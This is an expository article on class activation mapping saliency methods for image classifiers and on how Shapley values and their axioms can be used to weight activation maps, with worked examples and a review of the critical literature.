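# Approximate Shapley values for weighting visual features in saliency maps

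## Background: saliency maps as weighted sums, and the Shapley value

A saliency map is a heatmap that gives each region of an image a number for how much it contributed to one output of a vision model, such as the score for "tiger cat". Luque-Cerpa, Polgreen and colleagues point out in *Metric-Guided Synthesis for Class Activation Mapping* (2025) that a physician who uses a classifier on X-rays needs to know which part of the X-ray led to the diagnosis. "Contributed" has no single definition, and different methods produce different maps for the same image and model.

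Many commonly used saliency maps are weighted sums. The model computes a stack of coarse grids as it processes an image, and the saliency method multiplies each grid by a weight and adds the results. One proposal for choosing the weights comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley worked out in 1953 how to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among its participants.

### From pixels to probabilities

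A convolutional neural network is a stack of layers, most of which apply filters. A filter is a small grid of numbers learned during training. At each position in the image, the layer multiplies the filter's numbers by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products, so the result is large wherever the pixels resemble the filter's pattern. The results for all positions form a new grid, called an activation map or feature map. Each filter produces one map, and its slot in the layer is called a channel. A function called ReLU then sets every negative value to zero. The next layer applies its own filters to the whole stack of maps. Early filters respond to edges and colours, while deeper ones respond to larger patterns such as parts of objects.

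VGG16 is a good example because much of the work on saliency maps uses it. Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, built it from 13 convolutional layers with 3×3 filters. The input is a 224×224-pixel colour image. Pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each 2×2 block, halve the width and height at intervals, while the number of channels rises from 64 to 512. The last convolutional layer produces 512 activation maps of 14×14 cells each.

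Everything after that layer is the head. In VGG16 it consists of one more pooling layer and three fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input. The last of these returns 1,000 numbers, one per class. These are the logits, and they can take any value, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits $y^1, \dots, y^{1000}$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p^c = \frac{\exp(y^c)}{\sum_j \exp(y^j)}$$

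Fully connected layers discard the spatial grid, so their outputs don't correspond to particular places in the image. Most methods therefore take their maps from the last convolutional layer, which keeps the grid and already represents fairly abstract patterns.

### The weighted sum

Write $A_k$ for the activation map of channel $k$ and $w_k^c$ for its weight when the question is about class $c$. The saliency map is

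$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_k^c A_k\Big)$$

For VGG16 this is a 14×14 grid, which the method enlarges to the image's size, usually by bilinear interpolation (filling in the pixels between cells with averages of their neighbours), and rescales for display. Each cell corresponds to a 16×16-pixel block of the image, so the map is coarse however good the weights are.

The family takes its name, class activation mapping or CAM, from Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*. Their version needs a network with a very simple head: add up each activation map over all its cells, then feed the totals to a single linear layer. Leaving out a bias term, which they set to zero, the logit is

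$$y^c = \sum_k w_k^c \sum_{x,y} A_k(x,y) = \sum_{x,y} \sum_k w_k^c A_k(x,y)$$

The second expression swaps the order of the sums. Its inner sum gives a value for each cell $(x,y)$, and these values form the map and add up exactly to the logit. The weights don't have to be chosen, since they are the ones the network already uses in its last layer. (The ReLU in the general formula came later.) For one photograph of a domed building, Zhou and colleagues found that the map for "dome" highlighted the round upper part and the map for "palace" highlighted the flat lower part. Both maps were computed from the same activation maps with different weights.

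The method works only with certain network heads, so VGG16 and most other networks of the time needed their fully connected layers removed and further training before CAM could be used. In most cases this lowered classification accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points. AlexNet, an older network, lost 8.5 points, most of which Zhou and colleagues recovered by adding two convolutional layers.

Grad-CAM removed the restriction. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, left the network alone and took the weights from gradients. The gradient of a logit with respect to one cell of an activation map is the rate at which the logit changes when that cell's value changes slightly. Grad-CAM averages this rate over the $Z$ cells of the map:

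$$w_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{x,y} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_k(x,y)}$$

Grad-CAM computes all 512 weights with one forward pass and a partial backward pass. On the kind of network CAM requires, every cell of a given map has the same gradient, proportional to the weight in the last linear layer, so Grad-CAM's picture differs from CAM's only by a constant factor, which rescaling removes. On any other head, using the averaged gradient amounts to replacing the head with a linear approximation that holds near the current activations.

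That approximation may not closely match what happens when evidence is actually removed. Selvaraju and colleagues compared their maps with occlusion maps, made by masking one patch of the image at a time and recording the change in the score. The rank correlation, averaged over 2,510 images, was 0.254, higher than CAM's 0.208. They took this as evidence of faithfulness, but a correlation of 0.254 is still weak.

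### Why the choice of weights is the whole problem

For a given image and model, the activation maps are fixed. Jung and Oh (2021) conclude in *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* that the quality of the saliency map therefore depends only on the weights, which most methods had chosen by heuristic. Grad-CAM++ modified the gradient average with higher-order derivatives. Score-CAM dropped gradients, masked the input image with each activation map in turn and used the resulting scores. Ablation-CAM set one activation map to zero at a time and used the fraction by which the logit fell. XGrad-CAM started from stated axioms, but its derivation covers only ReLU networks. Each of these weights is a reasonable guess at importance, but the methods define importance differently.

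Benchmarks did little to settle the matter. In one test, Selvaraju and colleagues drew a box around the brightest region of each saliency map and counted how often it missed the labelled object. Standard Grad-CAM had an error of 59.65%. Using the largest gradient in each feature map instead of the average gave 59.96%. Using absolute values, which discards the difference between evidence for a class and evidence against it, gave 58.19%, slightly better than the standard method. They pointed out that most images in the test contain only one class, so confusing classes has little effect on the error. Dropping the final ReLU had a much larger effect, raising the error to 74.98%. A saliency map can also score well on this kind of test by highlighting the object, whether or not the model relied on it.

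Researchers still use and extend CAM and Grad-CAM, which are a decade old. Luque-Cerpa and colleagues built a program that searches through candidate weight formulas and keeps the one that scores best on a metric the user chooses. Sahar, Madni and colleagues (2026), in *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, compute weights from first and second derivatives, with parameters that adapt to each image, and apply them to vision transformers as well as convolutional networks. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, lists reliance on heuristics as the weakness these methods share.

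A small invented example shows how a sensible heuristic can go wrong. Suppose a network has three activation maps, A, B and C, whose cells add up to $a = 4$, $b = 4$ and $c = 2$, and a head that computes the logit for "cat" as

$$y = \min(4,\ a + b) + c$$

A head with ReLUs can do this, since $\min(4, a+b) = 4 - \mathrm{ReLU}(4 - a - b)$. Suppose A and B both respond to the cat's face and C to its tail. Because $a + b$ is 8, far above the cap of 4, a small change in A or B doesn't affect the logit, so Grad-CAM gives both a weight of zero. Ablation-CAM also gives both a weight of zero, because either one alone still reaches the cap. Both methods therefore produce a map of the tail. But setting both A and B to zero lowers the logit from 6 to 2, so the face accounts for most of the score. Detecting this requires measuring the effect of removing several maps together.

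### Cooperative games and the Shapley value

Cooperative game theory studies what groups of players can achieve. In the notation of *Cooperative Games* (Serrano, 2007), the players form a finite set $N = \{1, \dots, n\}$, a coalition is a subset $S$ of $N$, and the worth function $v$ assigns a number $v(S)$ to each coalition. The marginal contribution of player $i$ to a coalition $S$ is the change in worth when $i$ joins, $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$.

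Serrano illustrates this with a parliament of 100 seats in which 51 votes pass a bill. One party has 35 seats and five others have 13 each. A coalition has worth 1 if it can pass a bill and 0 if it cannot. The large party's marginal contribution depends on which parties have already joined the coalition. It is 0 if the large party joins one small party (48 votes, too few), 1 if it joins two or three, and 0 again if it joins four, which have 52 votes without it. No single contribution measures the party's power, so Shapley averages them in a particular way.

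The easiest way to state the average is the one in Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*. Let the players arrive one by one in random order, all orders being equally likely, and pay each player the marginal contribution to those who came before. The Shapley value is the expected payment. With $P_i^\pi$ for the set of players who precede $i$ in the order $\pi$,

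$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\pi} \big[v(P_i^\pi \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^\pi)\big]$$

The large party turns a losing coalition into a winning one exactly when it arrives third or fourth of six, so its value is 1/3. The small parties share the remaining 2/3 equally and get 2/15 each.

The other common form runs over subsets instead of orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

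The two are equal because a player's marginal contribution depends only on which players came before, not on their order. We can therefore group together all the orders in which exactly the players in $S$ come before player $i$. The members of $S$ can arrive in $|S|!$ orders, and the players after $i$ in $(n - |S| - 1)!$ orders. The product of these two numbers, divided by the $n!$ possible orders of all players, is the fraction in the formula.

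The fraction also equals $\frac{1}{n}$ divided by the number of coalitions of size $|S|$ that leave out player $i$, so every coalition size has the same total weight. Each very small or very large coalition gets much more weight than a medium-sized one because there are fewer coalitions of its size.

To use this for a saliency map, treat each activation map as a player and let $v(S)$ be the logit when only the maps in $S$ are present and zeros replace the others. In the example with the cat, the six orders give these marginal contributions:

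| Order of arrival | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| A, C, B | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| C, A, B | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A and B split the 4 points that either could have supplied alone, so the face appears on the map again. The subset form gives the same result for A. A contributes 4 to the empty coalition (weight 1/3), 4 to the coalition of C alone (weight 1/6), and nothing to any coalition that contains B, for a total of 2. The three values add up to 6, the full logit, as required by one of the fairness axioms that single out the Shapley value. Here $v(\varnothing)$ is zero. A real head usually returns a nonzero logit even when all its inputs are zero, and the values then add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$.

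### The cost of exact values

The formula uses the worth of every coalition, and $n$ players form $2^n$ coalitions, including the empty one. Three players require 8 evaluations of the head. Twenty require 1,048,576, which would take about 17 minutes per image at a thousand evaluations a second, and thirty would take 12 days at the same rate. The 512 channels of VGG16's last convolutional layer form about $10^{154}$ coalitions, too many for faster hardware to help. Treating the 196 positions of the 14×14 grid as the players still leaves about $10^{59}$. The ordering form doesn't reduce the number of evaluations, because its $n!$ orders use the same $2^n$ worths.

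If the head is linear, an activation map adds the same amount to the logit regardless of which other maps are present, so any one of its marginal contributions is its Shapley value. Jung and Oh note that this holds for ResNets at the last convolutional layer, where only pooling and one linear layer remain. This is not true of VGG16, whose head has ReLUs between its fully connected layers, so Shapley weights for its 512 channels have to be estimated.

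## What makes a weighting fair

The main argument for Shapley weights is a proof that only the Shapley value satisfies four conditions of fairness. "Fair" here describes how a rule divides a score among components, not whether the model treats people fairly. If a lending model lowers applicants' scores because of their ethnicity, a fair division gives ethnicity its full share of the score, but the decision is still unjust.

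The two senses of fairness are connected in practice. *Measuring Unfairness through Game-Theoretic Interpretability* (2019) applies SHAP, a family of explanation methods built on the Shapley value, to individual predictions so that people can judge whether each one was fair. However, *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes models that Slack and colleagues built to discriminate on a protected feature without their SHAP explanations revealing it.

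### The four axioms

Write $\phi_i(v)$ for the weight that a rule gives to component $i$ in the game $v$. Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues (2022), in *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning*, state the axioms for games in which the empty coalition is worth zero. In a slightly more general form they are:

- Null player: if $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S)$ for every coalition $S$ without $i$, then $\phi_i(v) = 0$.
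- Symmetry: if $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S \cup \{j\})$ for every coalition $S$ that contains neither $i$ nor $j$, then $\phi_i(v) = \phi_j(v)$.
- Linearity: $\phi_i(av + bw) = a\,\phi_i(v) + b\,\phi_i(w)$ for any two games $v$ and $w$ with the same players and any numbers $a$ and $b$.
- Efficiency: $\sum_i \phi_i(v) = v(N) - v(\varnothing)$.

For activation maps, the null-player axiom gives zero weight to a map that never changes the logit, whatever other maps are present. Symmetry gives equal weights to two maps if swapping one for the other in any coalition leaves the logit unchanged. *Shap-CAM* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) explains linearity with a score that combines the outputs of two sub-networks. Each map's weight for that score should combine its weights for the two outputs in the same proportions. Linearity also helps explain why a model prefers "cat" to "dog". The difference between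 the two logits is itself a score, and each map's weight for it is the map's weight for "cat" minus its weight for "dog".

Shapley proved that exactly one rule satisfies all four axioms.

### A game with a redundant pair

Take the cat example again, with A and B responding to the face and C to the tail, but suppose that the tail now counts only beside a face. The worths are

$$v(\varnothing) = v(C) = 0, \quad v(A) = v(B) = v(AB) = 6, \quad v(AC) = v(BC) = v(ABC) = 8$$

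The marginal contributions are now:

| Order of arrival | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| A, C, B | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| C, A, B | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Sum | 20 | 20 | 8 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 3.33 | 3.33 | 1.33 |

When C arrives first, it adds nothing because there is no face yet. The next arrival then adds 8, with 6 for the face and 2 for the tail, which now counts. C's share is therefore 1.33, even though it adds 2 whenever a face is already there. The three shares add up to 8, the full score.

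### Why only one rule is left

The standard proof of uniqueness breaks a game into very simple games. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that later characterisations use the same kind of argument.

In the game for a set of players $T$, a coalition is worth $c$ if it contains all of $T$ and zero otherwise. Players outside $T$ are null players, so they get nothing. The members of $T$ are interchangeable, so they get equal shares. By efficiency the shares add up to $c$, so each member gets $c/|T|$. The axioms other than linearity therefore determine every weight in this game.

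Any game with $v(\varnothing) = 0$ is a sum of such simple games, one for each non-empty set $T$, and there is only one way to write the sum. The coefficients follow from the smallest sets upwards:

$$c_T = v(T) - \sum_{R \subsetneq T} c_R$$

Linearity then fixes the weights for the whole game:

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{c_T}{|T|}$$

In the example, $c_A = c_B = 6$ and $c_C = 0$. The coefficient $c_{AB} = 6 - 6 - 6 = -6$ cancels the double counting of the face. The other coefficients are $c_{AC} = c_{BC} = 2$ and $c_{ABC} = -2$. A's weight is $6 - \tfrac{6}{2} + \tfrac{2}{2} - \tfrac{2}{3} = 3.33$ and C's is $\tfrac{2}{2} + \tfrac{2}{2} - \tfrac{2}{3} = 1.33$, as in the table.

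So at most one rule can satisfy the axioms, and the average over orders satisfies them. In each order, the marginal contributions add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$ and a null player contributes zero, so the same is true of their average. Averaging also preserves sums and multiples of games. Symmetry holds because swapping two interchangeable players in every order only rearranges the list of orders.

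### The three properties of SHAP

Work on saliency maps often takes its axioms from SHAP instead of from Shapley. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, explain a prediction with a linear function

$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z'_i$$

where $z'_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent. They list three desirable properties.

Local accuracy means that $g$ equals the model's output when every feature of the original input is present. When $\phi_0 = v(\varnothing)$, local accuracy is the same as efficiency.

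Missingness gives zero weight to a feature that was already missing from the original input. It is easy to confuse with the null-player axiom, which gives zero weight to a feature that is present but has no effect. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) calls the null-player axiom "missingness". Jung and Oh, who brought SHAP's properties to class activation mapping, treat every activation map as present in the original image, so missingness in Lundberg and Lee's sense never applies there.

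Consistency requires that if feature $i$'s marginal contribution to every coalition is at least as large in a second model as in the first, its weight must be at least as large too. Game theorists call this strong monotonicity. Young proved in 1985 that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies it together with efficiency and symmetry. His theorem assumes neither linearity nor the null-player axiom. The null-player axiom follows from these three conditions, because a null player has the same marginal contributions as in a game where every coalition is worth zero, and in that game symmetry and efficiency give everyone zero.

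Lundberg and Lee dropped symmetry, arguing that consistency implies it. Van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, gives a counterexample: a rule that gives each feature its marginal contribution in one fixed order. Any single row of the table above is an example. The order A, B, C gives them 6, 0 and 2, which add up to the full score, and a component's share never falls when its marginal contributions rise. But the rule violates symmetry, because A and B are interchangeable and get different shares.

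The three properties alone don't exclude a rule that favours whichever channel comes first in the list. Adding symmetry back fixes this and leaves the Shapley value itself unchanged. The original claim still appears, for instance in *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025), and Jung and Oh also rely on only the three properties.

### Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM on the same game

Two rules take much less computation because they use only one marginal contribution per component. One removes each component alone from the full set, and the other adds each component alone to the empty set.

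| Rule | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 3.33 | 3.33 | 1.33 | 8 |
| Remove each from the full set | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Add each alone to nothing | 6 | 6 | 0 | 12 |

In the earlier example, the removal rule misses the face, while the addition rule counts the face twice and misses the tail. Both rules satisfy the null-player, symmetry and linearity axioms and fail only efficiency. The Shapley value averages the contributions used by these two rules with those in between. A contributes 6 alone, 4 on average beside one other component and 0 beside two, so its Shapley value is the mean of these, 3.33.

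Ablation-CAM, which Desai and Ramaswamy (2020), in *Ablation-CAM*, proposed in response to criticism of gradient-based methods, follows the removal rule. If $y_k^c$ is the logit for class $c$ after activation map $k$ has become zero, the weight is

$$w_k^c = \frac{y^c - y_k^c}{y^c}$$

In the example, the weights are 0, 0 and 0.25. The denominator is the same for every map, so if the logit is positive, the denominator only changes the scale of the weights. The method evaluates the head once per activation map and once for the full set. Jung and Oh reinterpret the method as an approximation to Shapley weights, though a less precise one than their own.

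Score-CAM is closer to the addition rule. Its starting point was a fault in Grad-CAM. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Score-CAM*, show an image for which three activation maps had Grad-CAM weights of 0.035, 0.027 and 0.021, and the one with the highest weight raised the score least when only the region it highlighted stayed visible. They therefore measure that rise directly. Score-CAM enlarges activation map $A_k$ to the size of the image $X$, rescales its values to run from 0 to 1, and multiplies the image by the result, $H_k$. With $X_b$ for a baseline image, which they set to zero, and $f^c$ for the logit,

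$$s_k = f^c(X \circ H_k) - f^c(X_b), \qquad w_k^c = \frac{\exp(s_k)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j)}$$

where $\circ$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. This differs from adding one activation map to nothing, because the network recomputes all its activation maps from the masked image. A mask made from A can let B through as well, and perhaps part of C.

For an image with a dog and a cat, applying a softmax to the weights made the "cat" map highlight mainly the cat instead of both animals. But the softmax makes every weight positive, so even a null player, whose Shapley value is 0, gets some weight. For example, scores of 6, 6 and 0 become weights of about 0.499, 0.499 and 0.001.

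Wang and colleagues tested Score-CAM on 2,000 ImageNet photographs by blanking the half of each image that the saliency map ranked lowest. The probability of the class fell by 31.5% on average, compared with 47.8% for Grad-CAM. The comparison somewhat favours Score-CAM, which computes its weights in much the same way as the test, by masking the image and measuring the score.

### From fair shares to the best explanation

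*TopoSHAP* (2026) cites the axioms as the reason that explainable machine learning adopted Shapley values. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) argues from uniqueness that SHAP is a "strict theoretical improvement" on an earlier method for decision trees, which lacks consistency. The full argument has several premises:

1. Explaining a score means dividing it among the components.
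2. A fair division satisfies the four axioms.
3. Only the Shapley value satisfies the four axioms.
4. The worth function correctly describes what the model does when components are absent.
5. The fair division is also the most informative account of how the model reached its score.

From these it follows that Shapley weights explain the model best.

Shapley values are provably the only weighting that satisfies the Shapley axioms, so the dispute is about whether satisfying them makes a weighting fair. Zheng and colleagues define "equitable" as satisfying the axioms. Any weighting that satisfies them is then equitable by definition, so calling it equitable gives no further reason to accept the axioms.

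The worth function presents what Kumar and colleagues call a catch-22. Replacing absent features without regard to the remaining ones can produce inputs unlike any in the model's training data. Replacing them with values that fit the remaining features requires a model of how all the features depend on one another, and can give credit to a feature that has no effect on the model's output. The four axioms don't settle this choice because they apply only once the worth function has been defined.

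### Is linearity a demand of fairness?

The axioms that give interchangeable players equal shares and null players nothing are hard to object to. Linearity is easier to question because it relates the shares in one game to the shares in another. Kumar and colleagues cite the game theorists Osborne and Rubinstein, who describe the axiom as "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two". Without linearity, many rules satisfy the other three axioms. One splits the total equally among all players who aren't null, which gives A, B and C 2.67 each. Another scales the removal rule's weights up to the right total, which gives 0, 0 and 8 and still produces a map of the tail alone.

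*Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) defends the linearity axiom on the grounds that relaxing it admits more rules and gives up the classical characterisation. This structural argument explains the axiom's purpose but doesn't show that linearity is a matter of fairness.

Young's theorem is a better reply because it replaces linearity with the condition that a player's share depends only on that player's own marginal contributions, which sounds much more like fairness. Suppose every coalition containing both A and B becomes worth 4 more. C's marginal contributions stay the same, but the scaled-up removal rule cuts C's share from 8 to 2.4, and the equal split raises it from 2.67 to 4. The Shapley value leaves C's share at 1.33 and divides the extra 4 between A and B. Someone could still prefer a rule in which a player's share depends on how much the others contribute,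 but would have to explain why C's share should change even though C's marginal contributions haven't.

Kumar and colleagues also concede that linearity seems necessary if the shares are to mean anything for additive models. In a linear model with independent features, each feature's Shapley value equals its coefficient times the feature's distance from its average, which is what most people would expect. The equal-split rule would instead give the same share to every feature that has any effect.

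They argue that the Shapley value is just as uninformative when the model isn't additive. Suppose a model multiplies its features together, and the features are independent and average zero. Every coalition except the full one has an expected output of zero, so all features get equal shares whatever their values. With values of 1, 2 and 10, the output is 20 and each feature gets 6.67. Equal shares are reasonable as a measure of the effect of a feature's absence, since removing any one feature brings the expected output to zero. But they don't show which change in value would affect the output most. Raising the 1 by one unit doubles the output, while raising the 10 by one unit increases it by only a tenth.

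### What happens to redundant components

Defenders of the Shapley value often count its treatment of duplicate features as a strength. In *LandscapeSHAP*, Milićević (2026) wants credit shared among duplicates rather than given to just one, and calls the Shapley value the only fair way to allocate credit. Williamson and Feng make a similar case for correlated features in statistics. They argue that removing one feature at a time can give zero importance to two features that each predict the outcome, whereas the Shapley value gives both the same positive importance.

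Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, accept the arithmetic but doubt that it solves the problem. In their example, an outcome depends on one feature with coefficient $\beta$ and variance 1, and all $d$ features are exact copies. Removing the feature does not make predictions worse, so the removal rule gives it zero. The Shapley value gives it $\beta^2/d$, which is also close to zero when there are many copies. Either way, a reader could conclude that an important feature hardly matters.

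The damage may be smaller in a saliency map than in a ranked list of features. If A and B highlight the same cells, the weighted sum adds their shares, so the face gets a total weight of 6.67 and the tail gets 1.33. But the total depends on which features are in the game. Without B, A would get 7 and C would get 1.

Verdinelli and Wasserman also show that the Shapley value can be large for a feature that has no effect on the outcome but is correlated with features that do. Their worth function is based on predictions from only the features present, so such a feature can help predict the outcome when the features it is correlated with are absent. When zeros replace absent activation maps, a map that does not affect the head's output is a null player and has a Shapley value of zero.

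Another response is to give up symmetry. Kumar and colleagues discuss a proposal by Frye and colleagues to average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. If A caused B, three of the six orders would remain, and the shares would be 6.67, 0 and 1.33. Kumar and colleagues consider the proposal's heavy dependence on prior causal knowledge a limitation. The proposal is of little use for channels in the same layer, because the network computes them in parallel and none causes another.

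### Does a fair share explain anything?

The premise most open to doubt is that a fair division of the score is also the most informative explanation. People ask different questions about a model, and dividing the score is a poor way to answer some of them.

The largest Shapley values don't necessarily identify the few components that are enough to produce the score. In the example, A and B have the two largest values but together score only 6, while A and C, or B and C, score 8. The Shapley value is not designed for choosing sets, and the axiomatic argument doesn't extend to methods that choose them. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) looks at methods that return a set of features instead of a weight for each, and finds that the corresponding properties don't single out one method.

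Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, search directly for a small set of image regions that supports a prediction, because useful evidence can depend on combinations of regions. They describe Shapley-style methods as only moderately faithful by comparison, which they attribute to those methods being unstructured or approximate. They measure faithfulness by how the model's score changes as regions are added or removed, which is close to what their search optimises.

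Credit could also depend on whether a cause was necessary. Kumar and colleagues draw on research by Miller and by Lipton into how people explain things to each other. In one of Lipton's examples, a beetle grows long wings if it lives at a certain temperature and has either of two mutations. People prefer to cite the temperature, because neither mutation was necessary given the other. Kumar and colleagues see this preference as fundamentally at odds with splitting credit, but the conflict is milder than they suggest, because the Shapley value also favors the temperature. If the outcome is worth 1, the temperature gets 2/3 and each mutation gets 1/6.

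A third question is how the output would change if a feature changed slightly, and a Shapley value doesn't answer it. Kumar and colleagues use the model $f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$ with a single input $x$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. At $x = 1$ the output is 2 and the average output is 0, so $x$ has a Shapley value of +2. But increasing $x$ would lower the output, because 2 is the maximum.

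In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that for any method that satisfies efficiency and a form of linearity, and for any reasonably rich class of models, there are models with identical attributions and opposite behaviour. A user who sees the attributions for one input therefore can't be sure of doing better than random guessing when deciding, for example, whether the model's output rises or falls as a feature increases near that input. This happens because the attributions also depend on how the model behaves at the baseline, far from the input. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then querying the model many times to answer it.

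The theorem covers small changes, but a saliency map usually has to show what the model would lose if evidence were removed. In the earlier cat example, where the head capped the face's contribution, Grad-CAM's zero weight for the face was correct for small changes but wrong for removal.

An activation map with a Shapley value of zero can still change the score when it is removed. Suppose two maps each raise the score by 1 when alone but cancel out when both are present. Each contributes +1 when added first and −1 when added second, so both Shapley values are zero, although neither map is a null player. The null-player axiom gives zero to components that have no effect, but other components can also receive zero.

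This undercuts a 2010 claim by Strumbelj and Kononenko, quoted in *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), that the axioms ensure that any effect of a feature shows up in its contribution. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves a related result: even exact Shapley values can give a relevant feature zero while giving an irrelevant one a nonzero share. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) defines a relevant feature as one that occurs in at least one irreducible rule for the prediction, meaning a set of feature values that guarantees the prediction but would not if any value were removed.

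*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) considers the objection that relevance in this sense and a share of the score are simply different quantities, and replies that the numbers would still mislead human decision-makers. Whether they do depends on what people take them to mean. Kumar and colleagues cite a study by Kaur and colleagues in which many data scientists misunderstood what a SHAP analysis represents and still used it to decide whether a model was ready for deployment. In another study, Weerts and colleagues found no evidence that SHAP helped users judge whether predictions were correct.

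The most careful defence, from Merrick and Taly, whose work Kumar and colleagues discuss, makes a narrower claim. It treats Shapley values as the answer to a contrastive question, which is why the model gave this output instead of its output for a reference input. For activation maps with a zero baseline, the question is why the logit is $v(N)$ and not $v(\varnothing)$. The Shapley value divides exactly that difference, and the axioms are good reasons to divide it this way. But they don't show that a person looking at a saliency map is asking that question.

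## Which components are the players

The Shapley axioms determine how to divide a score among a given set of players, but not what the players should be. A network has several candidates, so two methods that both use Shapley values can produce different maps of the same photograph if their players differ.

### Four kinds of player

The activations of a layer fit in a table with one row per channel and one column per position. VGG16's last convolutional layer fills 512 rows and 196 columns. With $A_k(j)$ for the value of channel $k$ at position $j$, the candidates are:

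- A channel is a row, $A_k(1), \dots, A_k(196)$. Its weight is the share of the score that comes from one learned pattern, wherever in the image the pattern occurs.
- A position is a column, $A_1(j), \dots, A_{512}(j)$. Its weight is the share that comes from one place, whatever patterns the network found there.
- A factor is a table of the form $u(k)\,f(j)$, a mixture of channels $u$ multiplied by a spatial pattern $f$. Matrix decomposition writes the activations, or most of them, as a sum of such factors. A factor's weight is the share that comes from channels that tend to be active together.
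- An image region is a set of pixels in the photograph, such as a square or a patch of similar colour. Its weight is the share that comes from those pixels.

Removing a channel, position or factor changes the table, so only the head has to run again, but removing a region means rerunning the whole network because the photograph itself changes.

A position also differs from the image region it sits over. By the last convolutional layer of VGG16, each column depends on a patch of up to 196×196 pixels, which is most of the 224×224 image. So zeroing the column over a cat's ear leaves traces of the ear in the neighbouring columns, whereas painting over the ear in the photograph removes those traces too.

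### Weights for a map, or the map itself

Jung and Oh treat each channel as a player because they expect each activation map to represent distinct high-level information. For VGG16, this gives 512 Shapley values, one per channel, which contain no spatial information. These values produce a saliency map only when used as weights in a sum of the activation maps.

Zheng and colleagues make each position a player. The 196 Shapley values form a 14×14 grid, and enlarging this grid to the size of the image gives the saliency map. When the players are image regions, each pixel in the map takes its region's value.

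A layer with two channels and two positions shows the difference. Suppose the head simply adds up the four activations, and zeros replace whatever is absent:

| | Left | Right | Channel's Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Channel 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Position's Shapley value | 5 | 1 | Logit: 6 |

With positions as players, the map is (5, 1), and its cells add up to the logit. With channels as players, the map is $4 \times (4, 0) + 2 \times (1, 1) = (18, 2)$, and its cells add up to 20, which has no meaning in terms of the score. The left side is now nine times as bright as the right instead of five, because channel 1's large activation counts once in the weight and again in the map that the weight multiplies.

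Both sets of Shapley values are exact and satisfy all four axioms. For a head like this one, the position values also equal the original CAM up to a constant factor. Cai proves this for networks that average each activation map and then apply one linear layer.

### SHAP-CAM, Shap-CAM and ShapleyCAM

Three methods have almost the same name, and a search that ignores capital letters cannot separate the first two.

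| Method | Source | Players | How it estimates the values | What it draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP-CAM | Jung and Oh, 2021 | Channels | Random orders of the players | Activation maps weighted by Shapley values |
| Shap-CAM | Zheng and colleagues, 2022 | Positions | Random orders of the players | The Shapley values |
| ShapleyCAM | Cai, 2025 | Positions | First and second derivatives | Activation maps weighted by averages over positions |

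SHAP-CAM is often written with a subscript for the number of orders it averages over, such as SHAP-CAM₁₀₀ for 100 orders. Jung and Oh use it mainly to check that Shapley weights are useful. They recommend LIFT-CAM, which has the same players and estimates their Shapley values in one backward pass.

ShapleyCAM is the hardest to place, because it starts from one kind of player and ends with weights for another. Cai's approximation gives position $j$ the value

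$$\phi_j = \sum_k W_k(j)\,A_k(j)$$

where $W_k(j)$ depends on the derivatives of the score. A variant called ShapleyCAM-H draws these values directly. Plain ShapleyCAM first replaces $W_k(j)$ with its average over all positions, which leaves one weight per channel. Cai's reason is that gradients can be noisy, while the activation maps preserve the layout of the image more dependably.

Cai acknowledges that, after averaging, the cells of the map are generally no longer the Shapley values of the positions, and that the averaged weights aren't Shapley values of the channels either. The exception is the layer just before global average pooling, where $W_k(j)$ is the same at every position and the two variants coincide.

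### From 2,048 channels to ten factors

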